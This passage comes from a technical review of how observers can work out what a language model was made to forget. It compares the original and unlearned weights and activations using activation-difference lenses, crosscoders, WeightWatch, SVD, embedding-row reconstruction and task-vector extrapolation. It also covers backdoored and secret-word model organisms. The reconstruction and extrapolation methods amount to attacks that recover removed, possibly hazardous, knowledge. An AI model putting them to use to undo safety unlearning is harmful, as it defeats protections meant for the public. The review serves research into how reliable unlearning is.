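Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Training had implanted false facts in 20 of them, such as wrong advice about baking cakes. It had taught six others to give bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, six to play a guessing game while concealing a secret word, and one to express a love of cats.

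To avoid relying on their own reading of the word lists, the researchers gave a GPT-5-based agent the words from Patchscope and the logit lens, along with samples of steered text. The agent had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning, and in some versions it could also send prompts to both models. A second language model, which was given the right answer, graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had found the general subject, and higher grades required details.

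| What the agent had | Broad objective (grade 2 or higher) | Detailed description (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no ADL results | 39% | 1% |

The middle column matters more to an observer of an unlearned model, because knowing the general subject is already target leakage. However, the 33 models combine only 12 objectives with seven base models, and most are false-fact models.

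The comparison doesn't require the version from just before the fine-tuning. For five sets of false facts in two models, Minder and colleagues subtracted the activations of a much earlier version, from before the developer trained the model to chat. The difference then also included the effects of the chat training, but the agent's grades were about the same. An observer might therefore be able to use an earlier public version if the developer keeps the one from just before the fine-tuning private.

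The chat training hardly showed because it covers so many subjects. When Minder and colleagues examined chat training by itself, they found little or no readable trace. Training image-and-text models on a specific domain is broader than training on one set of false facts, and it left weaker traces that were still partly readable.

Later work confirms that several tools can recover this information. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to possible next tokens, without using activations. It recovered words about cake baking from one of the false-fact models, and "kitten" and "furry" from the model with a preference for cats. An observer who can get full token scores from both models may not need the weights.

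In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a language model that had learned to describe activations to turn activation differences into sentences. On three of the bad-advice models, an agent given these sentences earned an average grade of 2.67, compared with 3.55 for ADL and 1.80 for an agent that could only send prompts. They also tested 80 models that concealed a secret word, and found that the most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, in the fixed text that opens every conversation. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at those tokens are the same whatever the user asks, and the observer can get a useful difference there without choosing any test text.

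A reader of this kind always produces some words, even when the difference contains none. In Blasi Núñez and colleagues' tests, the descriptions often mentioned "book" and "song" for models that were hiding quite different words. An observer would need to compare a suspect model's reading with those of several other models before trusting it. Readers can also miss a hidden word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that readers trained on the activations of fine-tuned models could become unable to name the word those models were hiding, even though a reader trained on the original model could still name it. Somebody investigating an unlearned model would probably be safer with a reader trained on the original.

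### Overfitting to uniform data, and what mixing changes

Minder and colleagues suspect that the readable shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document concerns cake baking, a model can predict all of them slightly better by moving its activations towards baking on every input. Training doesn't penalize this, because the documents include no text on other subjects.

They tested the idea by undoing the shift. Let $P$ be the projection onto the average difference $\bar\delta$. As the fine-tuned model ran, they replaced its activations with

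$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{before}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{after}},$$

which restores the earlier model's value along that one direction and leaves everything else alone. All three models they tried then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well. Two of them, a Qwen and a Llama model, became better at predicting general text, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse on general text, but it also did so when the researchers replaced its activations along unrelated directions, so its result is hard to interpret.

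If uniform data causes the shift, mixing in unrelated data should reduce it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 general ones. Adding just 4,000 made the traces much weaker, and with equal numbers of both, no agent averaged above grade 2. But the models also learned the false facts less well. This drop was largest for a small Llama model, whose trace had almost vanished with only 4,000 general documents. Training on fewer false-fact documents had a similar trade-off.

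Some of the improvement may therefore have come from weaker learning. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried to control for this by adjusting the training so that every version of a model displayed its implanted behavior about equally often. They trained 61 small models and read them with several tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the oracle clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons, more accurate in two, and made little difference in the other four. The logit lens results somewhat favored mixing as a protection, and the steering results were too sparse to support a conclusion. These findings suggest that mixing can't be relied on to hide a topic, though they don't refute the earlier finding because the tools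 weren't quite the same.

The training method greatly affected how easily the oracle could read a model. Szablewski and colleagues trained the new behavior into some models during the usual preference-training stage rather than in a separate round afterwards, and these models were often among the hardest to read. Models that learned the behavior by imitating another trained model's outputs were also hard to read on average. The oracle identified the behavior 16% of the time in these models, compared with 41% in models trained directly.

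Researchers who build such models for practice now consider it a flaw if the training objective is easy to read from activation differences. *How to train your model organism* (2026) scores a model by the share of ADL words that reveal its training objective. A developer could apply the same score to an unlearned model before releasing it.

### What should carry over to unlearning

The 33 models that Minder and colleagues studied had each acquired a fact, a habit or a preference. None had undergone unlearning, so the 91% figure is not direct evidence about models that have.

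Something similar plausibly happens in unlearning. A forget set is usually very uniform, and developers often train on it many times. The adapters in Mou and colleagues' study were trained on a single question and answer 600 times. If a constant shift away from Montenegro lowers the forget loss, training will tend to produce it, just as it produces a constant shift towards cake baking.

However, the sign would be different. Learning about baking moves a model towards baking, so words like "cake" appear at the top of the list, whereas pushing a model away from a topic would probably give that topic's words unusually *low* scores. To find them, the observer would also have to translate $-\bar\delta$ or look at the bottom of the logit lens's ranking, which Minder and colleagues had no reason to do.

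The analogy is weaker when the forget set is small. The false-fact models were trained on 40,000 documents, and training on fewer left a weaker trace. The forget set for one TOFU author contains 20 questions. Unlearning a whole field, such as hazardous biology, is closer to the false-fact setting than unlearning a single person.

The retain set probably matters more. It works much like the unrelated data in the mixing experiment, since training penalises shifts that spread to other subjects. The protection this gives presumably depends on what the retain set contains. In TOFU, it contains questions about other invented authors. A general shift away from authors and books would hurt performance on those questions, but a shift away from Montenegro specifically might remain. Someone reading the difference might then see a name, or fragments of one, rather than a subject.

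ADL also reads only the middle layer, so it could miss the kind of late-layer change that *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* reports.

### Why the average may say nothing after RMU

RMU is the method for which ADL looks least suitable. The retain part of its loss is proportional to the average of $\|\delta(x)\|_2^2$ over the retain set, so training directly shrinks the activation difference on ordinary text. A vector's average can't be longer than its root-mean-square length:

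$$\big\|\mathbb{E}\,\delta(x)\big\|_2^2\le\mathbb{E}\big\|\delta(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

If the retain set resembles the observer's random texts, RMU therefore limits the same average difference that ADL reads, at least in the layer where RMU works. The difference doesn't disappear completely, since Chen and colleagues' classifiers could recognise RMU from activations on unrelated questions. But a difference consistent enough for a classifier to detect may still not translate into any words.

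Text about the removed topic causes a large difference, but RMU pushes those activations towards a random direction $u$. For a forgotten text $x$, successful training gives

$$\delta(x)\approx cu-h_0(x).$$

The second term contains information about the topic, with a minus sign. But Arditi and Chughtai found that activations on targeted subjects became much longer after RMU, so $cu$ would dominate the difference. Patchscope would still return 20 words, the ones closest to a random direction, and a capable agent might well invent a theme that connects them.

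The length of the difference would be far more useful than its direction. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the observer's 10,000 texts concern the removed topic, and that the difference has length 100 on those texts and length 1 in random directions on the rest. When the observer averages the differences, the ten texts contribute a vector of length 0.1, and the other 9,990 together contribute one of about 0.01. The average therefore points almost exactly along $u$, and no translation will connect it to the topic. If the observer instead sorts the texts by the length of their difference, the ten relevant texts come first, and anyone who reads them will see what they have in common.

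This would require looking beyond the first five tokens, because a text about virology may not mention the subject that early. The test texts would also have to include the removed topic. No general corpus includes Carmen Montenegro, so the observer would have to supply a list of names and measure the difference for each.

Fine-tuned models show a milder version of the same effect. In the models with a secret word, Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that, on their squared-distance scale, prompts about the guessing game moved activations roughly three to five times as far as neutral prompts. RMU is designed to keep activations on neutral text unchanged, so the contrast should be much greater after RMU.

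LUNAR's activation differences might be easier to translate, because LUNAR shifts activations away from the forget set's average and towards the average for prompts the model already declines. On a forgotten question, translating the difference should give words of refusal, and translating its negative could give words about the forgotten topic. But LUNAR also has a retain term that keeps activations on other text unchanged, so random web pages would probably reveal as little as they do with RMU.

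### Activation comparisons on models that did lose something

Published work on unlearned models comes close to testing these ideas. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which presents an attack on RMU-type methods, computes the mean activation difference between the unlearned and original models and calls it the "unlearning direction". However, its attacker has part of the forget set and so already knows the topic.

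Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, asked whether comparing two models can reveal which training example is missing. They used small models on simple tasks, not language models, and made each deletion by retraining without one example, so every removal was genuine. Across 502 models, they missed many deletions when they looked only at the outputs. In one dataset, they could detect 7.8% of the deletions only by examining activations outside the part that feeds the final classification, and others remained undetected even then.

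This is evidence that a model's activations can reveal a deletion even when its answers don't, including after exact unlearning. However, the detection relied on a list of known candidates, and Luo and colleagues calibrated their test using retrained models that an outsider wouldn't have.

They also proved how much information such a test needs at a minimum. Suppose the observer has $n$ possible targets and a linear score for each, and wants every score to be at least $a$ when its own target is the missing one and at most $b$ in size otherwise. With $\rho=b/a$, the vectors the observer scores must span at least

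$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho^2}$$

dimensions. For TOFU's 200 authors and $\rho=0.1$, that is 67. A 7-billion-weight model typically has 4,096 numbers in each activation, so there is plenty of room to distinguish 200 removals. The result doesn't guarantee that the differences will in fact be distinct, and it says nothing about whether anyone could put them into words.

### Crosscoders, which read a change from the texts that trigger it

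Sorting texts by the size of the difference treats the change as a single quantity. A crosscoder divides it into many parts. It is a small network trained to describe the activations of two models using one shared list of features. For each piece of text, an encoder $\Psi$ takes both models' activations, $a^{\text{o}}$ from the original and $a^{\text{u}}$ from the unlearned model, and keeps only the few most active features:

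$$z=\text{TopK}\big(\Psi([a^{\text{o}};a^{\text{u}}])\big).$$

Two separate decoders then try to rebuild each model's activations from the same $z$:

$$\hat a^{\text{o}}=zD^{\text{o}},\qquad \hat a^{\text{u}}=zD^{\text{u}}.$$

Each feature $j$ therefore has two decoder vectors, $d_j^{\text{o}}$ and $d_j^{\text{u}}$, and comparing their lengths shows which model uses it:

$$R_j=\frac{\|d_j^{\text{o}}\|_2}{\|d_j^{\text{o}}\|_2+\|d_j^{\text{u}}\|_2}.$$

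A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. A value near 1 means the feature belongs mostly to the original model, so unlearning has suppressed it, and a value near 0 means it belongs mostly to the unlearned model.

Researchers interpret a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for a common subject. This gives crosscoders an advantage over ADL for RMU. Converting RMU's random direction into a list of words doesn't reveal the removed topic, but if a feature for that direction activates mainly on texts about viruses, researchers can identify the topic from those texts.

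The ratio can mislead. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared a base model with its chat version and found that an older type of crosscoder often assigned features to the chat model alone when they weren't specific to it. A newer type, BatchTopK, keeps only a limited number of the strongest feature activations across a batch of texts, and may avoid the problem.

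### MNEME and the side effects of RMU

In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied BatchTopK crosscoders to unlearned language models. They used RMU to remove the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests from Zephyr-7B and two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on WMDP fell to about 30%, while general performance stayed at about 52%.

The MNEME system has no access to the forget set. It runs both versions of a model on about 200 million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and trains a crosscoder with roughly 100,000 features on the activations at layer 14. The lengths of a feature's decoder vectors indicate whether both versions share it or one version mostly uses it. A language model reads the texts that most strongly activate each feature and writes a short description, which a further step reduces to a subject of one or two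 words.

Kassem and colleagues compared the resulting subjects with the MMLU categories on which the unlearned model had got worse. MNEME's accuracy was 96% for the smaller Llama, 98% for Zephyr and 92% for the larger Llama. (The paper's abstract gives "up to 95%".) Choosing categories at random scored 47%. Using GPT-4o to predict which subjects would get worse, based on the fine-tuning domain, also did much worse than MNEME.

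These scores measure how well side effects were predicted, with the school and university subjects that RMU had damaged as the correct answers. The study didn't test whether an observer could identify the removed topic from a list of those subjects. Some damaged subjects are very close to the target, as virology and computer security were in Li and colleagues' experiments with CUT, so the list would probably point to the right general area. But GPT-4o's poor result suggests that the link between a target and its side effects is loose, so inferring the target from the damage may also be difficult.

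Accuracy also doesn't count how often MNEME named a subject that had not got worse. In another experiment in the paper, on a model that had learned to write insecure code, random guessing had a precision of 100%, meaning that every subject it named had got worse. That is very unlikely unless nearly all the subjects on the list had got worse, in which case a method that named every subject would do very well. The paper gives no precision figures for the unlearned models, so the same problem may affect the 92–98% scores.

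As forgetting increased, the distribution of decoder lengths shifted towards smaller values, which Kassem and colleagues interpret as a sign that the original model's features were being progressively suppressed. An observer could perhaps use this shift to judge how strongly a developer had applied unlearning. In a separate check, Kassem and colleagues passed fine-tuning data through the crosscoder and compared the features it activated with those MNEME had described. About 40% matched closely, a moderate result. This is the closest the study comes to testing whether the features identify the training data itself.

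Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about ordinary crosscoders in *Delta-Crosscoder*, a later paper with the same lead author. They argue that these crosscoders consistently miss the changes that matter after narrow fine-tuning. A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, and features that both models use all the time contribute most to that accuracy. A small change on a rare subject barely affects it, so training is unlikely to produce a feature for that change.

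Their remedy sets some features aside for the differences and adds a loss for predicting them:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\big\|\delta-(D^{\text{u}}-D^{\text{o}})^{\top}z_\Delta\big\|_2^2,$$

where $z_\Delta$ contains only the reserved features (the notation is adapted). On ten fine-tuned models, including ones with false facts and secret words, the modified crosscoder did about as well as ADL. None of the ten was an unlearned model.

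MNEME may have avoided this weakness because RMU makes large changes and because biology and computer security appear often in the Pile. Neither condition would hold if the removed topic were a single invented author. An ordinary crosscoder would probably not learn a feature for Montenegro. Even if a modified one did, someone could describe the feature only by running the crosscoder on text about Montenegro.

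In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) have already shown that an observer can name the concepts erased from an image generator without knowing them in advance. Their method starts from the difference in the weights.

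## Reading the removed topic from weight differences

An observer who has both the original and the unlearned model can also subtract one set of weights from the other. This takes no test text, and the difference contains every change that unlearning made to the model. But for a 7-billion-weight model, the difference is 7 billion numbers, most of them tiny. To interpret them, the observer can look for the few directions that account for most of the change in each layer. They can also check the table where the model stores one row of numbers per token, because some unlearning methods change only the rows for tokens they trained on.

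### Splitting the difference into directions

Suppose a tiny layer has two inputs and two outputs. The first input is large when the text is about Carmen Montenegro, and the second when it is about cookery. These are the layer's weights before unlearning ($W_0$) and after it ($W$), and the weight difference:

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}5&0.6\\5&3.3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=W-W_0=\begin{pmatrix}3&-0.4\\4&0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

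Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of pieces of the form $\sigma\,u\,v^{\top}$, from the largest $\sigma$ to the smallest. Here it gives

$$\Delta W=5\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+0.5\begin{pmatrix}-0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In each piece, $v$ is the input pattern that the change responds to, $u$ is the direction in which it moves the output, and $\sigma$ is how far it moves it. Here $\Delta W$ shifts the output by 5 units for text about Montenegro and by half a unit for text about cookery, so an observer who saw only $\Delta W$ could tell that training had concentrated on the first input. In a real layer, each pattern mixes thousands of unlabelled inputs, so the observer still has to work out which topics the pieces with large $\sigma$ respond to.

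There is a reason to expect the large pieces to reflect the training data. When a layer computes $z=Wa$ from an input $a$, one step of gradient descent on one example changes $W$ by $-\eta\,g\,a^{\top}$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ and $\eta$ is the step size. After $T$ steps on the same input, the total change is

$$\Delta W=-\eta\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big)a^{\top},$$

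which is a single piece whose input pattern is $a$ itself. A forget set has more than one example, but 20 questions about the same author produce similar inputs, so much of their effect should add up along a few shared directions. The retain set adds pieces of its own, and nothing guarantees that the largest one belongs to the removed topic.

### Checking which conversations match the change

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this idea in a monitoring method called WeightWatch. In each layer of the unlearned model, the method takes the two matrices that write the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks into the model's activations. It subtracts the original model's weights from each matrix and keeps the 20 leading $u$ directions of the difference. It then runs the unlearned model on ordinary chats and records, for each direction, the lowest and highest cosine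 similarity with any token's activation. WeightWatch flags a later conversation if any token's similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range.

False alarms become rarer as conversations accumulate. If ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the $n$th one sets a new high on a given direction with probability $1/n$, and a new low with the same probability. With $t$ directions, the chance that the $n$th conversation causes a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$, which is about 7% for 1,000 directions and 30,000 conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan measured lower rates, probably because one odd conversation tends to set new highs or lows on several directions at once.

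They tested the Harry Potter model that Eldan and Russinovich had released and the RMU version of Zephyr-7B from Li and colleagues:

| Model | Removed-topic questions flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms, ordinary chats | False alarms, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B without Harry Potter | 86.0% | 91.0% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 34.2% | 36.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

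For this test, they used a language model to filter the removed topic out of the ordinary chats. An observer who doesn't know the topic can't filter it out, and any chats about it would widen the recorded ranges and make later questions on it look normal. Biology chats may have lowered the RMU figure in a similar way. The filter was meant to keep general educational biology, and Ko and colleagues found that RMU also disrupts a good deal of harmless biology, so those chats could have widened the ranges. This is only a guess, and RMU's changes may be harder to detect this way.

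Even a 36% detection rate would help someone with a list of candidate topics. If they asked 20 questions about each, the removed topic would get about seven flags, and an average topic would get almost none. Rare topics probably cause more false alarms than average, so it would be sensible to run the same questions through an ordinary fine-tuned version of the model for comparison.

Zhong and Raghunathan also report that intervening along these directions restored part of what the RMU model had lost, but restored little in the Harry Potter model.

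### Searching ordinary chats for an unknown topic

In a second experiment, Zhong and Raghunathan ran each unlearned model on about 50,000 unfiltered conversations and looked at the ones that set the record high or low on each direction. This is much closer to what an observer with no idea of the removed topic would do.

In one of these conversations, the Harry Potter model was asked for a story about Hermione Granger and set it at the "Hogwarts School of Magiccraft". In another, the RMU model replied to a news article about West Nile virus with a string of unrelated words and symbols.

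Most of the record-setting conversations, however, had nothing to do with the removed topic. For the Harry Potter model, 94 of roughly 5,200 (1.8%) mentioned "Harry Potter". The name still stands out, because the same search found at most four mentions in each of five other models.

The RMU model's target would have been harder to guess from word counts. "Virus" appeared in 30 of its record-setting conversations, compared with 11 of the Harry Potter model's. But "cooking" appeared in 79 and "baking" in 44, also more than in the Harry Potter model's (52 and 22). Someone who didn't know the target might have suspected that the developer had removed a recipe collection. It would be better to look first at conversations with incoherent replies.

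The search also can't find a topic that the chats never mention. It worked for Harry Potter because people often ask chatbots for stories about the character. For Carmen Montenegro, the observer would again have to supply candidate names.

WeightWatch also needs the original model. Zhong and Raghunathan tested a version that applies SVD to the changed model's weights without subtracting the original's. On five backdoored models, which behave normally until a secret trigger appears in the prompt, this version flagged every triggered prompt in two and did no better than chance in another. An observer therefore can't rely on this version when the original model is private.

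### Translating directions into words

If the observer could read the directions directly, they would not need chats. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) translates the leading $u$ directions into ranked lists of tokens. The paper tests this method only on backdoored models, so we don't know whether it works on unlearned ones.

One of their translators was the logit lens, which does not account for the effect of later layers on a direction. A newer translator, the J++-lens, first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates this effect. In one test, a model mentioned whales in its answers whenever the prompt contained a certain code. The highest-ranked whale word was 28th in the combined list from the logit lens and first with the J++-lens. The J++-lens put a word naming the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 test settings.

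SVD can't distinguish $u$ from $-u$, because flipping the signs of both $u$ and $v$ leaves $uv^\top$ unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore translate both $u$ and $-u$, which would also catch a removed topic whose words score unusually low.

An unlearned model is a bit like a backdoored one in which the removed topic is the trigger and the hidden behaviour is a refusal, a wrong answer or noise. The $u$ directions describe what the model does, so they would often reveal the behaviour and not the topic. After refusal training, an observer would probably read words like "sorry" and "cannot". Petrowitsch and colleagues found refusal words among the first hundred tokens for models they had trained only to refuse harmful requests. After training on substitute answers, the words might be the substitutes, and after RMU they would probably be meaningless. Gradient ascent and NPO look more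 promising for the observer because they act directly on the probability of the true answer, so words from that answer might appear when the observer translates $-u$.

The topic should show up in the input patterns, $v$. For matrices that read from the model's activations, an observer can check which tokens produce activations that best match $v$. Petrowitsch and colleagues used this to look for triggers. In a model they had trained to criticise Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him, "musk" ranked first. In one that brought up whales when asked about classical music, "bach" ranked second, after "assistant".

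The trigger also often ranked high in control models trained on the same prompts without the hidden behaviour. The method therefore finds the inputs a model was trained to recognise, whether or not they trigger any behaviour. This is a drawback when searching for backdoors, but less of one for unlearned models, where an observer mainly wants to know what training focused on.

Retained data would make the result harder to interpret, though. The list for the Musk model also included "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett", presumably because the training data contained neutral answers about other public figures. If a developer unlearned Montenegro while training on other invented authors, the list might include several of them, with no sign of which one was the target. The method would also find nothing if unlearning changed only matrices that write into the activations, as RMU often does.

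Some of the words would have nothing to do with the training data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, took two unrelated, harmless fine-tuned versions of the same model and ranked all tokens by how strongly the weight changes acted on them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflected the model that both versions came from. To correct for this, Khilar trained several more harmless versions and measured how many standard deviations a token's score lay above its average in those versions. After this correction, a piece of the trigger phrase ranked first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Anyone reading an unlearned model this way would want similar comparison models, which they could train if the original model is public.

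The share of training devoted to the target also matters. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor examples made up 20–50% of the training data. They warn that if the share were much smaller, the leading directions would mostly reflect the rest of the data. The share would be that small if a developer removed one person's data as part of a large routine update.

Renumbering a layer's hidden units also defeats the subtraction, because it makes every weight appear to have changed even though the model behaves exactly the same. In the whale model, renumbering moved the highest-ranked whale word from 1st to 101st with the J++-lens but did not affect activation comparisons. It is probably not a good way to hide unlearning, because each renumbered unit still has nearly the same weights as its counterpart in the original model, so an observer could match the units before subtracting.

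### Training a model to describe its own changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter to read weight differences without the decomposition. They made 4,760 versions of a model, each with a different hidden topic that it brought up only when the prompt contained a secret three-digit code. They trained one shared adapter on all but 100 of these, so that each version with the adapter attached would answer "What topic were you trained on?" with its own topic.

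They then attached the adapter to the remaining 100 versions. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic, and they averaged 4.76 for Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for Gemma3-4B. Without the adapter, answers to the same question scored about 1.2. A second adapter learned to summarise the news event that a model had been trained on, and its summaries averaged 4.22 and 4.56.

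Neither adapter could do the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 and 1.08 on news events, and the news adapter scored 1.22 and 1.16 on hidden topics, close to the scores without an adapter. Goel and colleagues suspect that their training data was too uniform and that a larger, more varied collection would help. They did not test either adapter on an unlearned model, and there is little reason to think either could identify the removed topic.

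An observer could train a new adapter by unlearning thousands of different topics from the same original model and teaching it to name them. This would be expensive, but each unlearning run can be short, and the adapter would work on any later unlearned version of that model, at least if the developer had used a similar unlearning method.

This approach might still fail, because the removed topic works more like the trigger than like the hidden topic. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to name the secret code, the adapters got it right in none of 100 test cases for any of the five models. They suggest that finding the input that triggers a behaviour may be inherently harder than describing the behaviour. However, a three-digit code is arbitrary, while a removed author or subject is connected to many other things the model has learned. Petrowitsch and colleagues' success with Musk and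 classical music suggests that meaningful triggers are easier to find in the weights.

### The word list in the embedding table

*TRACE* starts from a part of the model that needs no translation. The embedding table has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the rows for the tokens in its input. A training step on a batch of text normally changes only the rows it looked up. If "submarine" never appears during unlearning, its row stays exactly as it was. If $E_0(w)$ and $E(w)$ are the rows for token $w$ before and after unlearning, the observer can therefore collect

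$$V=\{\,w:\ \lVert E(w)-E_0(w)\rVert_2>0\,\}.$$

For a model that has unlearned Montenegro through gradient ascent, $V$ would contain the tokens in the author's name, along with "historical", "fiction" and every other token in the 20 questions and answers. Many of these would be common words like "the", but an observer who set those aside might well guess the subject. *TRACE* doesn't test this. It uses the tokens to rebuild the removed text, arranging them into sequences to which the original model assigns much higher probability than the unlearned one does.

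The TOFU experiments removed eight randomly chosen question-answer records from each model. With Llama-2-7B, the attack rebuilt 90–96% of them word for word, depending on which of six gradient-based unlearning methods was used. A rebuilt text counted if it contained all of the record's words in the right order, even with extra words. When 128 records were removed at once, the attack rebuilt 71% after gradient ascent and 73% after NPO. It rebuilt a smaller share from smaller models, with 68–79% for TinyLlama when eight records were removed.

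The attack did well partly because each model had trained on the text five times and memorised it well. The word list doesn't depend on memorisation, because a row changes whenever its token appears in training. The list also improved the reconstruction. On TinyLlama, the attack exactly rebuilt 76% of the news sentences removed with NPO when it used the list, and 55% when it searched the whole vocabulary.

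*TRACE* includes a test on WMDP, but it used the benchmark's harmless biomedical articles, so it is not evidence about hazardous text.

WeightWatch's chat search needs a topic that people often discuss with chatbots, whereas the word list works even for topics nobody has ever mentioned. The list is most informative when the forget set is small. Thousands of biology papers contain so many different words that unlearning them would change much of the embedding table, and the observer would have to rank tokens by the size of the change instead of noting which ones had changed.

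### When the word list grows or disappears

The retain set makes the list longer because its tokens change too. The paper shows this indirectly by comparing the full attack with a simpler search, which used the same list but chose sequences only by their likelihood under the original model. With Llama-2-7B on TOFU, the simpler search rebuilt 28.75% of the records exactly after each of the two methods without a retain term, and 7.5% after each of the four methods with one. The scores within each group were identical, as expected if the list depends on the training text and not on the loss. The full attack did almost equally well in both groups, so the extra tokens gave little protection.

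Fine-tuning on retained text after unlearning also adds words. A Llama-2-7B model that had unlearned news sentences was fine-tuned for two passes over up to 500 retained examples. The attack became less successful as the number of examples grew, but it still did better than the simpler search.

Nearly every row changes in models that use the same table to read tokens and to score possible next tokens, because each training step adjusts the scores for the whole vocabulary. Qwen2.5-3B is one such model. The researchers kept only the 6,000 rows that had changed most, out of roughly 150,000, and still rebuilt 65–71% of the TOFU records. Weight decay, a common training option that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, could also change every row. But it would shrink the rows of unused tokens by the same proportion, which an observer could detect and subtract.

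If the developer freezes the embedding table, none of its rows change, so there is no list. Khilar's fine-tuned models were trained this way. LoRA adapters usually leave the table unchanged too, as do methods like RMU and LUNAR that train only selected matrices inside the layers. The models on which *TRACE* succeeded had all been unlearned with gradient-based methods that changed the table.

Adapters may also help the observer because their weight changes are low-rank. The weight difference from a rank-8 LoRA adapter has rank at most 8 in each matrix, even after the developer merges the adapter into the model. If the original model is public, SVD of this difference recovers the space of input patterns that the adapter used. With those patterns, an observer could probably rebuild the gradient filter that Mou and colleagues' attack loses after a merge.

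*TRACE* also tests hiding the list by adding random noise to the updates during unlearning, using TinyLlama and gradient ascent. With fairly strong noise, only about 6% of the tokens the attack selected came from the removed text, and the average share of each text it recovered fell from 88% to 46%. The noise also weakened the unlearning, leaving the removed text's perplexity at 17.1 instead of 20.2. This looks like a fairly small loss for that much protection, at least on this one small model, although *TRACE* presents it as a serious trade-off.

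Discarding the smallest 85% of gradient components at each step still left the word list completely accurate. The share of exactly rebuilt sentences also stayed at 95% after storing the unlearned model at 4-bit precision, probably because this kind of compression usually leaves the embedding table at its original precision.

Exact unlearning protected the removed text much better. When the researchers retrained TinyLlama without the target sentences and compared it with the model trained on everything, the attack rebuilt 5% of the sentences exactly, versus 51% after NPO in the same setting. Retraining uses all of the retained text, so the changed rows no longer identify the words in the forget set.

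## Reversing the difference to recover knowledge

An observer who has computed the weight difference can subtract it from the unlearned model. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta_u$ for the unlearned ones, this gives

$$\theta_u-(\theta_u-\theta_0)=\theta_0,$$

which is just the original model. The observer needed the original to compute the difference in the first place, so they recover nothing they didn't already have. They might still gain something by subtracting more than the whole difference, which could exaggerate the removed knowledge, or by applying the difference to a third model. For weights, the evidence on both ideas is thin. It is much better for a related method that combines the two models' predictions.

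### Going past the original

Subtracting $1+\alpha$ times the difference gives

$$\theta_u-(1+\alpha)(\theta_u-\theta_0)=\theta_0+\alpha(\theta_0-\theta_u).$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is the original model, and positive $\alpha$ moves the weights past the original, further from the unlearned model. If unlearning lowered the probability of "historical fiction" as Carmen Montenegro's genre, the hope is that the new model gives it a higher probability than the original did.

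The idea comes from task arithmetic. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) defined a task vector as the change in a model's weights when it is fine-tuned on a task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting a scaled version of this task vector from the original model instead lowered the share to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size had no effect. So moving the original weights in the direction opposite to training can also produce the opposite effect. An observer would repeat this subtraction with an unlearned model in place of the toxic one.

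For one family of unlearning methods, the algebra guarantees a result. Some developers unlearn with task arithmetic itself, by fine-tuning the original on the forget set to get a task vector $\tau$ and then releasing $\theta_u=\theta_0-\lambda\tau$. Setting $\alpha=1/\lambda$ then gives

$$\theta_0+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}(\theta_0-\theta_u)=\theta_0+\tau,$$

which is the model the developer fine-tuned on the forget set and presumably never meant to publish. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) describes a newer method that extrapolates in a similar way from a model trained to memorise the forget set. If the developer's reference model is the public original, and the developer takes a single extrapolation step, the same calculation returns the memorising model. The observer wouldn't know $\lambda$ but could try several values.

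Gradient ascent and NPO offer no such guarantee. For a small step past the original, the log-probability of a forgotten answer changes by about $\alpha\,g\cdot(\theta_0-\theta_u)$, where $g$ is the gradient of that log-probability at the original weights. If the original has already memorised the answer perfectly, $g$ is close to zero and the step barely changes the log-probability. RMU looks even less promising, because a step past the original would push activations opposite to RMU's random direction, and the opposite direction is just as random.

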